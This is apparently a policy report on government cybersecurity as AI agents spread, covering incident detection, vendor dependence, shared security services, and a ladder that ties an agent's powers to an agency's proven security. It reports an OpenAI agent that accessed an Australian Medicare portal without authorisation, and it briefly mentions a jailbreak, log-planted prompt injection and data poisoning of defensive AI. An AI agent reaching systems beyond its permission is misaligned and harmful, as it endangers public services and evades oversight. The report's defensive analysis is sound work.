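Detection took 84 days. OpenAI didn't know for up to 54 of them, and found the episode only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. It then took 29 days to write to Australia. Services Australia, whose security operations centre is staffed around the clock, evidently did not notice the agent during that time. This is perhaps understandable, since a public statistics site receives queries from strangers all day and the visit seems to have been brief. The episode does show that round-the-clock staffing isn't enough if nothing in the logs looks alarming.

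The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff were supposed to check daily. A weekend passed before validation began. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying Guardian reports, adds that the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

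The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to CNN's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angrier about the delay, and called the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. Albanese said three other government systems may also have been affected.

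Albanese also said that his government knew of no precedent for an AI breach of a government system. The agent in Thailand's finance ministry may have been active at about the same time, and Taiwan had acknowledged AI-assisted attacks in August. Hackers were trying to get in in those cases, whereas the Australian breach seems to be the first known that nobody intended.

Australia's government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review of its own arrangements. It also ordered an urgent review of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations, including one to consider making AI developers report safety incidents within a fixed time. The government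 did not release the findings, so outsiders can't tell what was wrong with the portal.

A deadline for developers would have removed some of the 29 days, but none of the 54 days before them. OpenAI's delay was bad, but government agencies are sometimes slower. An audit found that Services Australia reported 117 of its 165 notifiable data breaches (71 per cent) to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

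### Who noticed

| Case | First known activity | Who brought it to light | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1 July 2026 | The government, by its own account; Dream published the details | At most 19 days |
| Thailand | Mid-to-late June 2026 | Hunt.io | About three weeks or more |
| Tajikistan | Mid-August 2026 | CloudSEK | Unknown; access lasted about seven weeks |
| North Africa | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown |
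| Australia | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI | 84 days |

Only Taiwan says that it noticed the intruders itself. In the other recorded cases, outsiders found the intrusions, including those at the Indian organisations in CERT-In's October advisory, none of which had noticed the agents in their systems.

This record is badly skewed, however. A government that catches an agent within the hour has little reason to announce it, so the known cases overstate how often defenders fail. They also overstate how often outsiders will discover an intrusion. Hunt.io and CloudSEK succeeded because the attackers left their own servers open, and Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. All three would have missed a careful group that ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

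Still, since outsiders often learn of an intrusion first, an agency gains a lot from being easy to warn. A security address that someone reads every few hours, a phone number that works at weekends and a rule about whom to tell next cost very little. Australia, which has far more resources than Tajikistan, lost four or five days because it lacked these, and the whole campaign in Taiwan lasted four days.

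### What good practice stops, and what gets past it

Several of these intrusions relied on common security weaknesses. In North Africa the attackers used stolen remote-access credentials, and in Tajikistan one railway employee's login was enough to reach the ministries' documents. The server in the Thai case held code for exploiting several known software vulnerabilities, and software makers usually publish fixes for known vulnerabilities. Multi-factor authentication, prompt patching and narrow permissions would probably have stopped or slowed much of this activity.

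Anthropic considers the mass production of new exploits by AI a danger, but sees a more pronounced risk in attackers who work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Attackers who use familiar methods more quickly still have to get past existing defences.

Those defences have a limit. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities and stolen credentials, according to The Record. Agencies can't patch a vulnerability until a fix exists, so a capable agent can probably get into some fully patched networks.

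Good practice includes noticing intruders who get in as well as keeping them out, and agents can be conspicuous. CNN reports that the AI research lab Transluce found that agents trying to get a photograph from a University of New Mexico collection in May sent a "flood" of requests, without success. Anyone watching the traffic would have had a fair chance of seeing that, but the benefits agency has nobody watching for about three-quarters of the week.

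### States without good practice

An agency that doesn't patch its systems or use multi-factor authentication is exposed to ordinary attacks as well as those carried out by AI agents. This includes agencies in rich countries, such as the British departments with many unfilled security posts. These familiar measures still work against many intrusions by AI agents, so a poor state can stop them without matching the attackers' technology.

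The falling cost of attacks is a worse problem for small agencies in small countries, which have partly relied on not being worth the trouble. Suppose a town's land register is worth $5,000 to a criminal and one attempt in four succeeds, so an attempt is worth $1,250 on average. Nobody would pay a skilled team $20,000 to try. If agents cut the cost of an attempt to $200, attacks become profitable, and they would still be profitable at $1,000. Anthropic similarly concludes from its cases that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet.

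If attackers' agents get better at finding unknown flaws, patching will protect less, and agencies will depend more on noticing intruders quickly. That requires staff who must be paid every month, though software can take over some of the work. For example, it can suspend any account that opens more than 200 documents a day, within seconds and at any hour. Such a rule would presumably have stopped the downloads from Tajikistan's document platform on the first day. But these rules sometimes lock out an honest employee with a deadline, and an attacker can trigger them on purpose to shut an office down. Someone also has to switch the accounts back on, though that can wait until morning.

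Defenders can use AI agents too, such as to sort through the 150 daily alarms at the benefits agency. This could help the smallest teams most. An agent that only reads logs and ranks alarms poses a modest risk. One that can shut down systems is riskier because it holds a powerful credential, and an intruder could mislead it by planting text in the logs.

An agency's own agents also change which activity looks suspicious. A thousand file reads at three in the morning are an obvious sign of trouble in an office where only people open files, but they may be routine once an agent works there at night. Staff can tell an intruder's reads from the agent's only if the agent has its own account and they know its normal pattern. The agent may also need connections between systems that used to be separate. Intruders followed connections like these from one portal to 21 systems in Taiwan, and from a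 railway to the defence ministry's papers in Tajikistan.

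## Having vendors or shared services carry the security work

An agency that can't monitor its systems at night or install fixes promptly can pay someone else to do it. The argument under test requires only that somebody does the routine security work, which could be a software vendor, a central government team or a foreign donor. AI systems might do some of it too. How much this helps a weak agency depends on which duties it can hand over and what happens when the provider fails or leaves.

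### Which duties a vendor takes over

An agency can call a vendor's model over the internet, run a vendor's model in a government-controlled cloud, or run a model on its own machines. The table shows who usually does which security work in each case, though contracts vary, especially for the government cloud.

| Duty | Vendor's model over the internet | Vendor's model in a government cloud | Model on the agency's own machines |
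|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Vendor | Usually the vendor and the cloud provider | Agency, if the weights are secret |
| Patching the servers | Vendor, for the servers that run the model | Cloud provider for the basic systems, agency for what it installs on them | Agency |
| Managing accounts | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Checking the data | Agency, with the bodies that keep the registers | Agency, with the bodies that keep the registers | Agency, with the bodies that keep the registers |
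| Answering for the decision | Agency | Agency | Agency |

When an agency calls a model over the internet, the weights never leave the vendor's servers, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, so nobody can copy them from the agency. The vendor also takes over much of the patching. A vendor with thousands of customers fixes a flaw in its servers once, and can pay staff to do it at night or on a weekend. The agency still has to patch its own databases, its staff's laptops, and the connectors through which the agent reaches its records.

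The other duties stay with the agency wherever the model runs. A vendor can't know that a caseworker who left in March still has an account, or that someone changed an income figure in the tax register. Kenya's health insurer would still have overcharged poor households if it had moved its contribution model to a better-run data centre.

Among the breaches described earlier, vendor hosting would probably have closed the gap in Senegal, if the identity authorities did miss a patch, and perhaps the one in Canada's export system. It would have helped Costa Rica less, because the intruder apparently had a valid login, although a vendor can refuse logins that lack a second proof of identity. Vendors can also introduce risk, as at the US Treasury, where the intruder got in through a supplier.

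### What the vendor holds

Attackers have more reason to target a supplier that serves many governments than any one of those governments. The leading AI developers probably have better security than most ministries, but assessors reportedly put them at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is not enough to stop a determined state. An agency also depends on its vendor to tell it about a breach, and Australia waited weeks for OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

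The harm depends on how much data the vendor keeps. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data to study and stop attempts to get around the model's safeguards. This is a reasonable safety measure, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that it puts the company at some disadvantage with customers. If the invented benefits agency sent 1,000 claims to such a model each working day, the vendor would hold the contents of at least 20,000 claims at any time. Someone who broke into the vendor could read them without touching the agency's systems, and the agency's logs would contain no record of it.

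Data held by a foreign company also falls under foreign law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a warrant or court order demand data that a US provider controls, even if it is stored in another country. Using a domestic data centre therefore gives less protection from foreign demands than officials sometimes assume.

The agency can reduce all of this by sending less, as Ukraine says it does with its registry data. A small program could replace names, addresses and identity numbers with codes before any text is sent, and restore them when the draft returns. Codes don't make a file anonymous, since a rare illness in a small town may identify the patient, but a thief would find 20,000 coded files much harder to use than 20,000 named ones.

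### When the service stops

A vendor can also stop serving the agency within hours. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, which the company had released only days before. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein explains that Anthropic can't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got its last reply shortly before 10 pm Eastern, nearly 4 am on Saturday in Paris and less than five hours after the order (Willison, 2026).

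The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the reason. The administration had learned of a jailbreak, which David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said enabled the use of a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. A foreign ministry would have had no way to judge this, because even the letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern.

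The ministry would also have had few ways to appeal. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. He calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and doubts that using a model remotely clearly counts as an export. Diplomacy didn't help much in the first week. The United States refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch".

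Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In return, it had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to DW.

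Suppose the benefits agency were outside the United States and had just moved its agent to Fable 5. A dispute in another country about software flaws would have made the agent unavailable for 12 working days, from Monday 15 June to Tuesday 30 June. Caseworkers can handle 200 of the 1,000 daily claims by hand, so the backlog would have grown by 800 a day to 9,600. Once the agent was back and handling new claims, caseworkers would have needed another 48 working days, until early September, to clear the backlog at 200 a day. Some people would have waited most of the summer for a disability payment.

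A better-prepared agency would have lost only one day. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, and the error message Willison received recommended an older one, Opus 4.8. An agency that had kept a set of old cases with known answers could have rerun them on Opus 4.8 on the Monday and switched over on the Tuesday. The lost day would have delayed 800 claims, and the agency would have needed four working days to catch up. An agency that had never tested another model would have had to choose between stopping and letting an untested one decide claims.

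The June order was also a mild test, because hardly any ministry could have built a public service on models that were a few days old. A similar order against a model that a tax office had relied on for two years would do more damage. An order covering all of a company's models would make its older ones useless as a fallback, so a second vendor is safer, preferably one in another country. The safest fallback is an open-weight model, because nobody can recall a copy or switch it off, which is also why stolen weights are such a problem.

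However, an agency that runs its own copy has to do the patching itself. A local company or a central government data centre could instead run an open-weight model for several ministries, so that they wouldn't have to patch it and no one abroad could switch it off. France has moved partly in this direction. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, reports that the French government responded to the order by adopting a model based on technology from Mistral, a French developer.

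### Rules that nobody outside can read

The June order might have been a one-off, but US policy since then gives foreign governments little basis for planning. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, calls the result "de facto licensing" and argues that the export controls made it voluntary in name only. In October the administration still hadn't published the framework. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*, a piece for the legal publication Lawfare, that it is still unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

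Britain has had to deal with this uncertainty. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute could test them. By 11 October it had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal is good news for Britain, and testing a model before release is different from buying access to it afterwards. But if access for one of the closest US allies can change twice in a few weeks, a finance ministry in a smaller country should probably not expect steadier access.

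American agencies can lose service too. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). Any government that relies on a single supplier therefore risks losing service, whether that supplier is foreign or domestic.

### Sharing security with other agencies and states

Round-the-clock monitoring takes far fewer staff when agencies share it. If keeping one post staffed at all hours takes five full-time people, 20 agencies that each staffed their own post would need 100. A shared centre with three analysts always on duty would need 15.

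Sharing also concentrates the risk. Suppose each of 20 agencies, working alone, has a 10 per cent chance a year of an attack that shuts it down. On average, two will shut down every year. If a shared centre has only a 2 per cent chance of such an attack, but the attack takes down all 20, the average falls to 0.4 agencies a year. Sharing cuts the average number of shutdowns to a fifth, but about once in 50 years all 20 agencies shut down at the same time. Indonesia's shared centre had this kind of failure in 2024. The agencies shared machines, but each was left to handle its own backups, which would have made recovery quick.

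Agencies also have to join a shared service for it to protect them. In Canada, only 87 of 204 organisations (43 per cent) appear to have used the central secure internet service, based on the auditors' figures. It is too early to know whether the Philippines' shared monitoring system will catch more intruders.

Ukraine provides the best evidence that moving data out of a state's own buildings can protect it. Ukrainian law required government data to stay on government servers until parliament changed it on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Ministries then moved many of their most important systems and records to commercial clouds with help from Microsoft and Amazon, within about ten weeks according to Microsoft. The state's digital services mostly kept running, though Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile strike targeted a government data centre. Microsoft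 sells cloud services and so had an interest in telling this story, but the basic point is hard to dispute, since a missile that hits Kyiv can't destroy a copy of the data stored in another country.

The move solved the problem of physical destruction, with emergency help that a country at peace may not get. It didn't make the registers safe from intruders. In December 2024 hackers knocked out registers run by Ukraine's justice ministry, including those for property and civil status, and full restoration took about a month.

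States can also pool their incident response. A small country that can't staff a national CIRT could in principle rely on a regional one, which would see attacks across several countries and warn the rest. In Africa this is still mostly an ambition. INTERPOL found that regional bodies lack the authority, funding and technical infrastructure to coordinate sustained responses, and that national cybercrime units have no formal arrangements for sharing information. By its own assessment, INTERPOL's UK-funded joint operation against cybercrime helped police forces dismantle criminal infrastructure in 2025. However, this police work is a different service from monitoring a ministry's logs for attacks in progress.

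Donor programmes have a mixed record. Albania's switch to continuous monitoring is one of the clearest improvements donors have supported, but it didn't help the municipality of Tirana, which ignored the warning it received. Senegal has hosted a French-backed regional cybersecurity school since 2018, and its identity authorities were later breached, though a single breach is weak evidence about a school whose graduates may work anywhere. Donors more often count workshops and people trained than publish figures that would show what their programmes achieve, such as patching times before and after.

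Donors also find it easier to buy equipment than to pay salaries for ten years, and salaries are the main cost of monitoring. Their funding can stop abruptly too. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, which had paid for cybersecurity work in Ukraine and elsewhere. A ministry that relies on a grant for overnight monitoring could lose that monitoring, much as a ministry whose agent runs on a foreign model could lose access to the model.

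### Whether AI can supply the missing capacity

If AI agents can break into networks, they can presumably also help defend them. Optimists hope that AI will soon find flaws, write the fixes, read the logs and respond to intrusions well enough that a weak agency needs few security staff. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a careful version of this case for the United States. It makes the benefit conditional on defenders having access to the models, a way to decide which flaws matter most, and an effective process for fixing them.

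AI has become very good at finding software flaws. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited previously unseen flaws in long-established, essential software in spring 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could do similar things. But the strongest models have gone only to a select group. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version, to look for vulnerabilities. That left well over 150 countries without access. Axios reported that the withdrawal of the newer models in June had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

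Some governments get access to advanced cybersecurity AI through alliances. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave NATO its most advanced cybersecurity AI in November 2026, and that NATO operators built and deployed agents in an exercise with the company's help. Albania is a NATO member, but Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal are not. Even in Albania, a municipal land office doesn't automatically get the same access as NATO's operators.

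Weak agencies may not need the strongest models, though. Anthropic argued in June that the disputed ability, reading code and fixing its flaws, was widely available in other models and that defenders use it every day. Anthropic was defending its product, but its claim fits how many government breaches happen, such as through a forgotten account without multi-factor authentication, which an agency can find without Mythos.

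Having access to a model also doesn't mean an agency can use it well. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June, technology leaders at US agencies said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks. This was in the country where the model is made. CSIS judges that AI can already speed up monitoring and some repairs, but that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings. Organisations that run pilots tend to have staff who can run them, so their results may not carry over to an agency with three security officers.

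The bigger difficulty is that finding flaws faster creates more work for whoever installs the fixes. Suppose software makers publish 20 fixes a month that matter to the benefits agency, and its staff can test and install 25, so they keep up. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, 40 fixes arrive each month and the backlog grows by 15. After a year the agency has 180 known flaws open. It is arguably worse off than if nobody had found them, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is and AI helps them exploit it sooner. CSIS warns of "severe vulnerability" in the period before defenders have their new tools fully in place, and that period will probably last longest in the agencies with the fewest staff.

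The agency can escape the backlog by installing fixes automatically, without testing them first. If one fix in 200 breaks something, 40 fixes a month would cause a breakage about every five months. For an agency with working backups, that seems clearly better than 180 open flaws. Automatic installation costs almost nothing, needs no AI, and could start this year. Vendor-hosted software is better still, because the vendor installs the fixes.

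Neither vendors nor shared services help with the old systems that hold many government records. Nobody publishes fixes for some of these systems any more. AI might change what a poor agency can do here, since a model that can read decades-old code could write a patch that no supplier would. But some experts cited by CSIS warn that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10 per cent of the time. That figure may already be too high for the newest models, and a small patch is safer than a whole program. Still, someone has to check that, for example, a patched pension system pays the right amounts, and the only person who knows how it works may have retired.

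An AI system that runs an agency's defences also needs protection. Besides prompt injection, CSIS describes attackers who feed such a system altered data so that its assessments are wrong. Agencies without security staff are the most tempted to let the system act alone and the least likely to notice when it goes wrong. If the system only reads logs and ranks alarms, an outside team can check a sample of what it dismisses. The agency would still need people to act on the alarms, and a vendor or shared centre could provide them at night.

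## Matching an agent's powers to an agency's security

Vendors and shared centres can take over part of an agency's security work, but these arrangements can take years to set up, and the agency has to decide what its AI agents may do in the meantime. One proposal is to expand an agent's powers only as the agency shows that it can secure them. For example, an agency that has proved it can cut off a stolen credential within an hour could let its agent read personal files, while one that has never tested this would limit its agent to published information. Agencies with weak security could then still use agents, and give them broader powers as their security improved. This works only if someone requires the proof, and existing guidance mostly contains no such requirement.

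### What the guidance asks for

The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five allied agencies comes fairly close to the proposal. It advises organisations to add access and autonomy in phases and to withdraw them after failures, but the pace depends on how well the agent behaves, not on how well the agency runs its security. The guidance does recommend good security work, such as regularly comparing the list of approved agents with those actually running and testing the response to a hijacked agent. But nobody has to see the results before an agent gets more access, so an agency can expand access without ever having made the comparison.

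The Directorate's later advice on using agents for cyber defence states the principle more directly. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". However, an agency can be confident without good reason.

Singapore's guidance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) rates a task by how much harm an error could do and how likely an error is. Harm depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether it can change records or only read them. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, its exposure to outside systems and the complexity of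 the task.

IMDA's case studies include Dayos, a company that sells AI automation and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, which make up 60 per cent of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection afterwards. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. The agent does not handle the last 10 per cent, which includes security changes.

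IMDA assumes that an organisation has a security team to set baseline protections and regularly attack the organisation's agents to find weaknesses. The benefits agency's three security staff would struggle to fit this in. However, if a vendor's product lacks security features such as narrow keys or logs of the agent's actions, IMDA advises the organisation to consider another product or a smaller task, for example one without sensitive data. The proposal would apply the same rule to the agency's own security.

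US federal rules are binding, but they mostly treat AI and security separately. The main AI memo, from the White House budget office (OMB), directs agencies to improve services while protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" uses, where AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before launch, assess their impact and monitor them. Whether these rules apply therefore depends heavily on how an agency describes a use. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). But if a busy recruiter accepts whatever the AI suggests, the AI is in effect deciding who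 gets an interview.

OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) makes each agency head responsible for assuring the security of what runs on the agency's network. A 2021 memo on logging graded agencies in four tiers, but the White House replaced it in May 2026 and presented the change as a cut in red tape, according to CyberScoop. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers the purchase of language models, but it addresses bias in their answers, not the buyer's security.

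The United States still comes closest to requiring evidence of security, because an official has to authorise each federal information system on the basis of a security assessment before it runs. But the official usually belongs to the agency responsible for the system, and mainly decides whether the system may run, not how much an agent inside it may do.

### A ladder of powers

The table below lists five powers, from safest to most dangerous. Before giving an agent a power, an agency should show the evidence in that row and every row above it. The middle column draws on guidance from IMDA and the six allied agencies. The last column is inferred from the breaches and calculations described earlier.

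| The agent may | Evidence based on published guidance | Further evidence, inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from public information | A named person responsible for the agent; a list of approved agents that matches those running | A test showing that none of the agent's accounts can open a personal record |
| Read personal records | Least privilege; a tested response to a hijacked agent | A complete inventory of accounts; a timed revocation outside office hours; logs from every system the agent can reach |
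| Draft decisions | A person who approves each decision; figures on how often reviewers overrule the agent | The share of planted false claims that reviewers catch; a rehearsed return to manual work |
| Take reversible actions | Logs the agent can't edit; a way to reverse its actions | A drill in which staff undo a day of its changes; clean copies older than the longest likely detection time |
| Take irreversible actions | A person who approves each action | A drilled response, at any hour, that is faster than the harm |

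IMDA's risk factors support most of this order, since they separate public from sensitive data, reading data from changing it, and reversible from irreversible actions. Treating drafting as a separate power is an inference. Drafts change nothing by themselves, but a reviewer with four minutes per case will accept most of them.

The six agencies advise sticking to low-risk tasks, so for now they would stop at public information. The rest of the ladder is for governments that go further, as several already have.

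Revocation time runs from when someone reports a credential stolen until the last system refuses it. An agency can measure it by having a colleague report a fake theft at a random hour. At the benefits agency, about three in four such drills would fall when nobody is at work. There is also a legal argument for gathering this evidence, since Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) contend in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a responsible public official could not authorise an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow someone to revoke it.

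Staff will hesitate to revoke an agent's credential if the office can't work without the agent. An agency should therefore rehearse manual work before caseworkers depend on the agent's drafts, for instance by switching the agent off one day every three months. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to carry out critical processes by hand, and recommends training to prevent this. Rehearsals would also show how many claims staff can handle without the agent.

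Undoing an agent's changes requires clean copies from before the changes began. If detection took 84 days, as it did in the Medicare case, 30 days of backups would not be enough.

An agency can also make an action safer instead of improving its own security. For example, it can hold bank transfers, which are hard to reverse once sent, so that staff have time to cancel them. If the benefits agency holds each payment for 72 hours, a payment that the agent triggers at 17:00 on Friday leaves at 17:00 on Monday, and staff have all of Monday to stop it. A long weekend would need a longer hold. The drawback is that everyone waits three days for their money, including people who can't pay the rent without it.

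The evidence also goes out of date, because staff leave and budgets shrink. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends "if-then" triggers that tighten controls automatically, and reviews on a fixed schedule, such as every three or six months. The paper does not test the framework empirically, but the idea is easy to apply here. If an agency fails a revocation drill, or half its security posts are empty for a month, its agent could lose the ability to change records until the agency meets the standard again. The agency should write this rule down in advance, since few managers will want to slow down a popular service because of a failed drill.

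None of this evidence shows that the agent does its job well. In a Singapore government trial with Google, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. It sometimes reasoned that it should include everything it had. An agency with excellent security that ran this agent could still send private information to the wrong office.

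### Where the benefits agency stands

The invented benefits agency has already given its agent more power than the ladder allows, since the agent can trigger payments.

The agency can probably justify letting the agent read personal records if it caps the agent's token and suspends it every evening. The agency still needs the account inventory as evidence, and that inventory should turn up credentials such as the old administrator password in the shared folder.

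Drafting decisions is harder because the agency needs enough reviewers. It receives 1,000 claims a day, and its caseworkers can decide 200 of them from scratch. If deciding a claim takes an hour and properly checking a draft takes 15 minutes, they can check 800 drafts a day. Checking the other 200 in full would take 250 more hours a week, or about six more reviewers.

The agency could instead let the agent approve the simplest 200 claims a day, hold the payments for 72 hours, and have people check a random 26 per cent, which needs only about two reviewers. This would also let the agent take reversible actions, so the agency would first need to undo a day of the agent's approvals in a drill and show that it can stop held payments. Until then, it would have to hire the six reviewers or let some claims wait.

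The agency should let its agent read records and draft decisions once the inventory is complete, and withdraw the agent's ability to make payments until the drill succeeds. The agency will not be able to support irreversible actions without outside help, because nobody is on duty at night to respond.

### Judging by country or by agency

Judging by country is simple because a vendor or donor could look up a score instead of inspecting hundreds of ministries and town halls. Agencies in the same state also share resources such as a national CIRT, the courts, the population register and the local supply of security staff. A very good tax authority in a weak state might have no national CIRT to call after an intrusion, and it might rely on a register of births that another ministry protects badly.

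But a country's score is a poor guide to the security of many of its agencies. Australia is in the top tier of the ITU's index, yet only 22 per cent of its federal bodies had reached the required level on all eight basic protections. Setting AI agents' powers by the national score would give agents in the other 78 per cent the same powers as those in the bodies that had reached it. Xavier makes a similar point about indices of AI policy, which should not be "mistaken for complete representations of real-world governance quality".

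A strong state can also lose capacity in one department. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports an IT official's view that the US Agriculture Department can't sustain human checks with its reduced resources. On the ladder, an agency without reviewers shouldn't let an agent draft decisions, however rich the country is. Staff shortages make agencies more eager to let agents act alone but less able to do so safely.

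The opposite mistake is to hold back good agencies in low-scoring countries. Suppose 10 of 100 agencies in one such country could pass every drill for reversible actions. A rule based on the country's score would deny their users a better service without making anyone safer.

It is better to judge security agency by agency, or even task by task, since an agency may protect its new payment system well and its old archive badly. The assessment should also cover the registers an agent relies on. A tax authority with strong security could let an agent correct the authority's own records but require a person to approve any change based on a poorly protected register of births.

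The owner of a shared register should in turn assess the security of the offices that connect to it. A weak municipality in a strong state can do more damage than its size suggests if its agent can open the national population register, much as one railway employee's login opened defence papers in Tajikistan. The register's owner is also well placed to run the drills, because it can report a fictional credential theft to the municipality and see in its own logs when the credential stops working. This evidence is hard to fake, and collecting it doesn't require many auditors, whom weak states often lack.

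Singapore's government has introduced programming agents in a similar order. GovTech, the agency that builds its digital services, started in October 2025 with its own staff, whom it could train itself. It kept the agents away from critical systems and from connections to outside tools, and it built central logging during the first phase. It also made some of its controls easier to use before anyone else had to follow them. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend the agents to programmers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

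### The cost of waiting

While an agency gathers its evidence, people still queue for certificates and wait for payments. Many officials already think that caution has gone too far. In an April 2025 White House statement, Greg Barbaccia, of the office of the US government's chief information officer, attributed a "widening gap" in federal adoption of AI largely to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement (White House, 2025). The ladder would add some bureaucracy. An agency with three security staff could end up spending the time it needs for patching on reports, so most of the evidence should come from security work itself, such as running a drill or matching a list of accounts.

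It is hard to say how much people lose by waiting, because there don't seem to be good estimates of what AI agents are worth to governments with little capacity. The figures that exist tend to come from better-equipped organisations. Dayos, for example, replaced its old IT request system in 45 days and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year, but it is a technology company using its own product. The benefits could be larger in poor countries, where officials are scarce, or smaller, because many records are on paper.

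Expanding an agent's powers one step at a time probably sacrifices less than it seems. At the benefits agency, a draft from the agent reduces the work on a claim from 60 minutes to 15. Letting the agent decide alone would save at most 15 minutes more, so three-quarters of the possible saving in staff time comes before the agent can change any records.

Staff may also use AI tools without permission while they wait. In 2023 the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive official data into generative AI tools, but Salahuddin and colleagues write that officials across Whitehall were already using them widely for drafting and correspondence. They also cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard, in which more than 80 per cent of workers used unapproved AI tools, 38 per cent had shared confidential work data with AI platforms and 52 per cent had no training in using AI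 safely. At the same rate, 190 of the agency's 500 clerks would have shared confidential data.

The survey covered workers in general, though, and UpGuard sells security products, so the share in ministries could be quite different. There is even less evidence about unapproved agents than about unapproved chatbots. Blycha and colleagues believe most organisations now have unapproved agents, but did not measure this.

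Salahuddin and colleagues argue that nobody in government is responsible for staff's use of unapproved AI tools. The formal remits of the IT, security, legal and procurement units don't cover a caseworker who opens a chatbot in a browser. The team compared five widely used governance frameworks and found that none dealt with unapproved AI tools specifically enough for public bodies. An agency's account inventory will miss these tools too, since staff often sign up with a private email address. To find them, the agency would have to check its network logs for traffic to AI services and ask staff what they use, without threatening to punish them.

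Staff use of unapproved chatbots is a good reason to grant the safer powers quickly. An agency could soon give staff an approved drafting tool that connects to no database, under a contract that limits how long the vendor keeps the text. Clerks would still paste in personal details, but the agency would know where those details went. Unapproved use is a much weaker reason to let an agent make payments. A clerk with a public chatbot usually exposes one file at a time, while an agent with access to the whole register could expose 2 million.

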